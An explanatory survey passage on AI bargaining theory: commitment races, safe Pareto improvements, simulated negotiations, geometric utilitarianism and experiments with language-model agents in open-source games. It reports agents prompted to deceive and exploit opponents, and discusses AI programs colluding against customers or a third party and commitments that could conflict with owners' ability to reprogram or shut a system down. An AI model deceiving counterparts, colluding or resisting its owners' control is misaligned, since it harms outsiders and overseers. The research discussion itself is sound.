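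Martín Soto, who wrote *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), disagreed with StrivingForLegibility on LessWrong. Soto accepts that the best response is not always the best policy, but thinks that what to do instead depends on the prior. In Chicken, for example, if Bob believes that 90% of programs swerve when they meet a committed one and the rest go straight, he commits, because he expects an average payoff of 1.8 from committing and 1.5 from following the traffic light. If Alice starts with the same belief, she commits too, and they crash. Soto also asked why holding to one standard of fairness should persuade others to adopt it, when they could instead punish anyone whose standard is too far from their own.

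In Soto's view, only a completely updateless agent could be sure that no information would ever harm it. But the world is too complex for any prior to cover, especially when it contains other agents, so an agent that binds itself forever will probably do so too soon. StrivingForLegibility answered that an updateless agent could adopt a policy of learning from evidence wherever that looked best. But where it looks best still depends on the prior. Soto accepts that some designs may be safe for all practical purposes, but doubts that any is safe for every prior.

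Even agents with sensible beliefs can make incompatible commitments because of timing. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation concerned with catastrophic conflict between AIs, gives an example in its April 2026 research agenda. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a resource, but each needs time to verify what the other has done, and both lock in 60% before they find out. Each could instead have promised to lower its demand if the two demands turned out to be incompatible. But that promise invites the other AI to demand more, so each may prefer to commit unconditionally.

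DiGiovanni's *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026) examines the period before each side knows which program the other has committed to. An agent might choose to stay ignorant during this period. Suppose Alice wants to use a sophisticated program but can't yet commit to it in a way Bob can verify. She could close the channel through which she would learn of his commitments, so that he has less to gain from rushing into a high demand. The risk is that Bob does the same. StrivingForLegibility, by contrast, holds that an agent should never give anything up to avoid learning something true. DiGiovanni also doesn't assume that the agents predict each other well enough to reach an equilibrium, whereas StrivingForLegibility's argument depends on Bob anticipating Alice's policy and adapting to it.

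### Safe Pareto improvements

The Center on Long-Term Risk's proposed remedy leaves the demands alone and makes conflict less destructive. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to how agents bargain that leaves all of them at least as well off, whatever their original strategies. In symbols, let p be the programs the agents would otherwise have used, f(p) the modified programs, and uᵢ the payoff to agent i. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement on a set P of possible programs if, for every agent i and every p in P:

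uᵢ(f(p)) ≥ uᵢ(p)

In one of the agenda's examples, two AIs negotiate over the values of a successor. A demands a 50% share for its own values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. The demands add up to 130%, so B sets it off. If both programs have a renegotiation step, they start with the same demands, but when these clash, both propose to fight for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they fight that way instead. Against a program without this step, each acts as its original version would.

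The agents could also agree to honour the result of a simulated war. Another option is a surrogate goal, an extra goal that an agent gives its successor so that others will threaten it instead of the original one. This works if the successor gives in to such threats as readily as it would have to threats against the original goal. A threatener then gets the same concessions, but carrying out a threat does less damage.

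None of these methods requires the agents to agree on what is fair, but making conflict less harmful might encourage them to demand more. The agenda proposes that an agent should make the same demands as if its counterpart had refused to take part. Agents might also insist on different improvements, which would bring back the original bargaining problem. The agenda cites a 2024 result by DiGiovanni and colleagues that, under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each will prefer an arrangement that leaves every agent at least as well off as if it had given in completely. For the two AIs that each demand 60%, this would guarantee both at least 40%. Probabilistic rejection gives one side just under 40% on average and the other just under 27%. The 2024 result also requires each agent to verify how the other would have behaved in other circumstances, and the Center wants to find versions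 that work without this.

The Center expects advanced AIs to use such methods by default, but worries that early decisions could rule them out. For example, developers might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then wiped out humanity, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The Center plans to test whether current models endorse irreversible commitments too readily. It reports that these models are mostly poor at reasoning about these ideas.

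### A treaty negotiated in simulation

The hypothetical negotiation in *To Boldly Code* puts several of StrivingForLegibility's ideas together. AliceBot and BobBot must play a complicated game without communicating, so AliceBot uses its logical crystal ball to work out how they would negotiate. The author calls the programs that play the real game Implementers, and the simulated copies that bargain Negotiators. Once BobBot has found its way to the negotiation, the two sides proceed as follows:

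1. AliceBot's Implementer gives both Negotiators the information they need.
2. AliceBot's Negotiator offers to discuss joint commitments, and lists the conditions that its Implementer will check before keeping one. A joint commitment narrows the set of joint policies that the programs may use, without necessarily choosing a single one.
3. BobBot's Negotiator replies with three conditions. AliceBot must have supplied all the relevant information, AliceBot must keep its side of the commitment, and the commitment must be fair by Bob's standard.
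4. The Negotiators settle on a commitment that meets both sets of conditions.
5. The Implementers verify the conditions and carry out a joint policy that the commitment allows.

Bob's standard of fairness differs slightly from Alice's, as if it gave her only $48 of $100 when she thinks $50 is fair. Alice designed the negotiation so that a limit on one side's gains also limits the other's, which keeps Bob from profiting from the difference. Each side gets $47.98, or $48 minus a small penalty to encourage the owners to agree on fairness in future. Together they keep $95.96 of every $100, so the surplus reported to the owners implies that about $1 billion was available.

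The result depends on the two standards being close. If Bob's standard had allowed Alice only $40, the same rule would have left each side with just under $40 and wasted a fifth of the total. BobBot must also be able to understand AliceBot's negotiation rules and work within them, even though Bob wrote BobBot without knowing Alice's social choice theory.

The story also makes generous assumptions about computing power. The set of joint policies is too large to search in full, and the programs can manage the search only because Alice found ways to discard large parts of it. They can't divide the work because they never exchange a real message. Each must do the whole calculation, so the weaker computer limits both. Each also needs to know how much computing power the other has.

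### Peace before trade

StrivingForLegibility extends the method from one negotiation to a network of them. Each agreement narrows the set of joint policies, and later agreements must improve on what earlier ones secured. The author would put peace first, so Alice might refuse to discuss trade until Bob has committed to peace, and then ask for less from trading partners who have made other useful commitments. The order matters because trade can make a later war worse, as when iron sold to raiders gives them material for weapons.

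The network should offer several routes to something as important as peace. StrivingForLegibility models this on how a web browser sets up a secure connection. The browser sends a list of the encryption methods it supports, and the server picks one or closes the connection. Similarly, Alice could require "(A or B) and (C or D)" before she negotiates, where each letter stands for a commitment that Bob could make. The requirements must not be circular. If Alice won't discuss A until they have settled B, and won't discuss B until they have settled A, they can never start.

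Probabilistic rejection works poorly at the peace stage, because rejection can mean war. Suppose Bob offers a peace worth $52 to him and $48 to Alice, who considers $50 each fair. If refusal only meant no deal, her program would have to refuse about 4% of the time to deter him. If refusal means a war that costs each side $1,000, refusing 4% of the time costs Alice about $42 on average, to punish a $2 shortfall. A much lower rate would deter Bob, since the war would hurt him too, but it would still mean roughly a 1 in 500 chance of war over $2.

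StrivingForLegibility would rather accept the slightly unfair peace and recover the $2 later, using leverage in trade negotiations. This suits disputes over money and other replaceable things, provided Alice will have enough to withhold later. The author would still flatly refuse a peace treaty that violated a basic moral rule. Peace here means a commitment not to start violence "unethically", and the author admits that much depends on what that word means. Two programs with different ideas of when violence is justified could disagree about whether they had made peace.

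## What the ideas offer AI alignment and cooperative AI

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want. The related field of cooperative AI studies how systems acting for different people can reach outcomes that suit all of those people. StrivingForLegibility's work is relevant to both, because a program that negotiates for Alice has to do what Alice wants and also deal with Bob's program.

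### Software that follows rules

People already hand many decisions to software, and StrivingForLegibility thinks most of it is safe because it doesn't want anything. A network router passes data along by fixed rules, without comparing possible futures and choosing the one it prefers. Systems that do care about outcomes are dangerous if they are good at achieving their goals and those goals conflict with ours. But a decision theory is only a method for getting from a situation to a policy, so a program can carry one out without caring about anything. FairBot, for example, has two possible moves and no goals. Writing programs that don't care about outcomes is the only safe way StrivingForLegibility knows to make software arbitrarily good at solving problems.

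The author's model for such software is emergency medicine. An emergency medical technician (EMT) treats patients on behalf of a doctor, the medical director, who is usually somewhere else. Several features of this arrangement carry over to software:

- EMTs follow protocols and don't devise treatments themselves. Alameda County, California, has a field manual with 186 pages of them.
- Each EMT has a scope of practice, which is a fixed list of the treatments they may ever give on their own authority.
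- Each treatment has conditions that call for it and conditions that rule it out. A patient who is unresponsive, with no breathing or pulse, needs CPR, unless a family member produces a valid do-not-resuscitate order.
- In a case the protocols don't cover, the EMT calls the director. If nobody answers, the EMT keeps to the standing rules.
- EMTs write a report on each patient, which others use to check their work and improve the protocols.

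A thermostat built on these lines never considers warming a house by starting a small fire, because fires aren't on its list.

One reader objected that a superintelligent system would understand medicine far better than its directors, and could try interventions with unforeseen side effects. In the same discussion, StrivingForLegibility pointed out that a new treatment has to go through a review board, a clinical trial and a regulator before it enters general use. StrivingForLegibility's preferred design for advanced AI, Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services, similarly divides work among many narrow systems with bounded tasks. A very capable system might propose a treatment, but other systems and people would test and approve it. This depends on how good the tests are, because a trial can assess a treatment that nobody understands, but only for effects that someone thought to measure.

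### When searching for the best option is safe

When nobody knows how to write the rules but it is easy to score the results, programmers use optimization, a search for the candidate with the highest score. That candidate may not be what anyone wanted. For example, if a government pays for dead cobras, some people will breed cobras.

In *When Can Optimization Be Done Safely?*, StrivingForLegibility considers optimization safe when people understand the search, the score and the set of candidates well enough to be confident in the result. Fitting a line to data meets this standard because every candidate is just a line, but searching over recurrent neural networks does not, because they can implement any program, including harmful ones.

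The same test applies when people search for solutions. *Optimization Markets* describes a buyer who posts a problem and pays for each improvement on the best solution so far. At $1 a point, someone who raises the top score from 45 to 50 earns $5. The author warns that such a market combines the dangers of optimization with those of markets, so buyers should use it only where both are safe.

*Safety Data Sheets for Optimization Processes* turns the test into guidelines. Designers should search a list of candidates known to be safe, which is more reliable than banning the ones known to be dangerous. They should check the results by hand and avoid deploying programs they don't understand. If a task needs a neural network, such as building a 3D model of a room from camera footage, the network should do only that, and a program that people understand should choose the actions.

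Large language models don't fit these guidelines. They are neural networks, and companies now deploy them as agents that choose actions. StrivingForLegibility called the standard way of training such networks "basically a recipe for disaster". The author's proposals are therefore mainly about building AI differently, and applying them to the AI that companies are building requires further argument.

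### Choosing for many people at once

Even a program that keeps to an approved list needs a way to choose between options that affect several people. A logical handshake needs one too, in the form of a shared social choice theory. *Delegative Decision Theory* mostly leaves open which theory to use, and the author later proposed geometric utilitarianism.

The standard answer comes from the economist John Harsanyi. If a group's choices obey the usual axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, and the group never passes up an option that is better for everyone, it must in effect be maximising a weighted sum of its members' utilities:

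H(u, φ) = ∑ φᵢuᵢ

Here uᵢ measures how well person i does, and φᵢ is that person's weight. Geometric utilitarianism multiplies the utilities instead, with the weights as exponents:

G(u, ψ) = ∏ uᵢ^ψᵢ

In both rules, the weights add up to 1. For G, each person's utility must also start from zero, which can represent their worst option or what they would have without a deal.

Suppose a program divides $100 between Alice and Bob, who each value every dollar equally, with weights of 0.6 for Alice and 0.4 for Bob.

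| Alice / Bob | Weighted sum H | Weighted product G |
|---|---|---|
| $100 / $0 | **60** | 0 |
| $80 / $20 | 56 | 45.9 |
| $60 / $40 | 52 | **51.0** |
| $50 / $50 | 50 | 50 |
| $0 / $100 | 40 | 0 |

The sum is highest when Alice gets everything, because it rises by 0.2 with every dollar that moves from Bob to her. With equal weights, every split scores 50. No choice of weights makes a compromise score higher than every other split. The product is highest when Alice gets $60 and Bob gets $40, in proportion to the weights. If the prize were a hat, which they can't divide, the product would be higher for tossing a coin weighted 60:40 than for giving the hat to either of them outright.

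That last preference violates the usual axioms, under which a coin flip can't be better than both of its possible results. StrivingForLegibility concludes that the axioms are wrong for groups. When one person gains exactly what the other loses, no weighted sum can represent a deal that both would accept voluntarily.

The author's main theorem concerns Pareto optimal outcomes, in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. For any such outcome p, there are weights ψ for which p maximises G. The proof assumes that the set of achievable utilities is bounded, includes its boundary, and contains every mixture of its members. It starts from the weights φ for which p maximises the sum, and converts them:

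ψᵢ = pᵢφᵢ / ∑ pⱼφⱼ

In the example, a split of $60 and $40 maximises the weighted sum only when both weights are ½, and then every other split ties with it. The formula then gives Alice 30/50, or 0.6, as expected. Conversely, if everyone has a positive weight, any outcome that maximises G is Pareto optimal.

The theorem covers unfair outcomes too. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 give Alice $99, so someone still has to decide what weights are fair. The split also depends on the zero point. If Alice would have $40 without a deal and Bob would have nothing, equal weights give her $70 and him $30. StrivingForLegibility acknowledges both points. The author divides the moral problem into deciding which options are acceptable, choosing the weights, and combining them into a decision, and claims to solve only the last. The author would also prefer that nobody build a single powerful system to choose for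 people in every area of life.

### What language models do with each other's code

StrivingForLegibility makes the case through argument and worked examples. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tests part of the underlying idea on language models, examining whether they can understand strategic programs and write their own.

For the first question, they took 239 programs people had written for the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma. Each model read a program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. To stop models from relying on names, the researchers also prepared a "masked" version without comments or meaningful class names, and an "obfuscated" version that replaced every name with a random string.

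| Model | Original | Masked | Obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |
| Mistral Small, answering directly | 40.2% | 47.3% | 41.5% |

The stronger models were clearly following the programs' logic, since scrambling the names only slightly reduced their performance. They did worse on programs that make random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

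However, the test is easier than the one a program faces in an open-source game. A program that always cooperates and one that punishes defection both cooperate against a constant cooperator, so they get the same label, even though an opponent gains by defecting only against the first. The library's programs also weren't written to fool the reader. Even at its best score, o4-mini made about 29 mistakes in 239, and an opponent could look for programs that cause such mistakes.

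In the second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. At each stage, both agents submitted a program that could read the other program's code, and the two programs played ten rounds. Each agent saw its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The agents played the Prisoners' Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains one point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points.

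The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified their strategies. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences against their opponents' tactics, and sometimes copied an opponent's logic. The deceptive agents made the most attempts at exploitation and were the only ones to use feints often, but they didn't substantially outperform their opponents. All three types earned most when paired with cooperative agents.

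Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated evolution, in which types that earned more than average became more common. In the Coin Game, the pure payoff maximisers took over. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, a population of cooperative agents was stable, but so was a population of deceptive ones.

It is unclear how much of the cooperation came from reading code. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoners' Dilemma, the agents settled on variants of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move and needs no access to code. Repetition can sustain cooperation by itself, so these results are weaker evidence for program equilibrium than cooperation in a single-round game would be. The experiment also didn't test logical handshakes, approved lists of actions or geometric utilitarianism.

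### From readable code to model parameters

A language model's own behaviour depends on its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and these are nothing like readable code. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, build a version of the theory for systems of this kind. Each player i chooses a number θᵢ, and cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

where θⱼ is the other player's number and σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The coupling γ controls how strongly each player responds to the other's parameter. At γ = 0, neither responds at all, as in an ordinary game.

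Both players start near θ = 0, where each cooperates half the time, and repeatedly adjust their own θ in whichever direction raises their own payoff. In the $100 machine, if Alice raises her θ slightly, she pays in $100 more often. But Bob's probability of paying in also rises, by γ times as much, and each of his payments brings her $200. She gains if 200γ exceeds 100, so both players learn to cooperate if γ is above ½. Oesterheld's randomly stopping program gives the same condition, with 1 − ε, its chance of copying the other player, in place of γ.

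For any symmetric game with two moves, Todorov and colleagues derive the threshold

γ* = (T + P − R − S) / (R + T − P − S)

as long as the denominator is positive. R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting against a cooperator and S for cooperating with a defector. With the common payoffs R = 3, P = 1, T = 5 and S = 0, the threshold is 3/7, or about 0.43. Simulations matched the formula closely.

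Learning to cooperate doesn't guarantee a stable result. With these payoffs and γ = 0.7, players who start near the middle move towards cooperation. But if both reach the highest permitted value, θ = 5, either can gain almost a full point by dropping to −5. The defector then cooperates 18% of the time, while the other player still cooperates 82% of the time. At γ = 1.5, full cooperation is an equilibrium.

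Todorov and colleagues also let the players learn how to respond to each other, using a small neural network. The players reached cooperation when the network started out strongly responsive, but not reliably when it started with no response either way. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which reinforcement learning agents that could inspect each other failed to settle on cooperation. Designers may therefore have to build in the responsiveness that makes cooperation worthwhile.

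In this model, neither player has to interpret the other's parameters, because the formula already specifies how each player responds to them. The paper also assumes full access to those parameters and covers only two players in a single-round game.

### Seeing the weights is not a proof

Having a real neural network's parameters is very different from knowing what the network will do. StrivingForLegibility hopes that programs could verify each other, drawing on research into ordinary software. *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* cites a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which programs found, exploited and repaired security flaws without human help. The winner, Mayhem, traces many possible paths through a program by treating the inputs as unknowns, as in algebra. Cloudflare and the US military have since used it to find thousands of bugs in their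 own code.

Proving that a program will never cheat is harder than finding a bug, though, because it means ruling out every bad path instead of finding one. It's harder still for a neural network, because anyone with the parameters can run it on one input, but there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. It can also be hard to state what to prove. FairBot looks for a proof that the other program outputs "cooperate". If an AI negotiates in ordinary language, faster proof search would help only after someone had defined what counts as cooperating in every possible conversation.

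Testing is less demanding than proof but still difficult for large programs. *Hunting Zombies* (2026) argues that many programmers greatly oversimplify the problem when they think good tests are enough to catch the bugs in a million lines of AI-written code that nobody has reviewed.

A more promising reply is to keep the neural network out of the final decision. A language model could write a short program to act for it, and the other side would only need to verify the program. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner see this as an advantage of open-source games because people can inspect and test the code and sometimes prove things about it, though their study used no formal verification. The approach also fits StrivingForLegibility's guideline that a program people understand should choose the actions.

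The proof would still cover only the program. Bob would also have to show that the code Alice's side checked is the code that runs, and that his AI can't get around it. If the AI can ask a bank to reverse the $100 payment, a proof that the program will pay doesn't protect Alice.

### Cooperation at someone else's expense

If AI systems learn to cooperate reliably, people outside their agreements could end up worse off. When Alice and Bob sell the same product, each can profit by undercutting the other, which keeps prices low. This is a Prisoners' Dilemma for the sellers, and their customers benefit from it. If the sellers use programs that cooperate to keep prices high, they avoid the dilemma, but their customers pay more.

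StrivingForLegibility describes how such a coalition could form. If A and B share a social choice theory and C does not, A and B can agree to act as a single player. If each player has two policies, A and B can choose any of four combinations, while C has only two options and may not know that the others are coordinating. The author notes that A and B might aim for the good of all three or only for their own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner suggest experiments with more players to see whether language model agents collude in this way.

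Geometric utilitarianism offers a partial answer. If the shared rule gives customers positive weight and measures their gains from what they would have under competition, it excludes any deal that leaves them worse off. But the handshake works equally well if the rule gives customers no weight. The handshake also does nothing to make a program serve its own user. StrivingForLegibility assumes that the software has an accurate picture of what the people involved care about. Achieving this is much of the alignment problem, and StrivingForLegibility remarks that it "probably took a lot of work".

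Handshakes can also conflict with human control. In the emergency medicine model, a good system follows its owner's valid instructions and doesn't resist if the owner reprograms it or turns it off. But if Alice can tell AliceBot to keep the $100 after BobBot has checked its code, BobBot can't rely on what it proved. Alice could give up the right to intervene once the programs have committed. Alternatively, AliceBot's code could list when she may step in, so that BobBot can consider this before it agrees.
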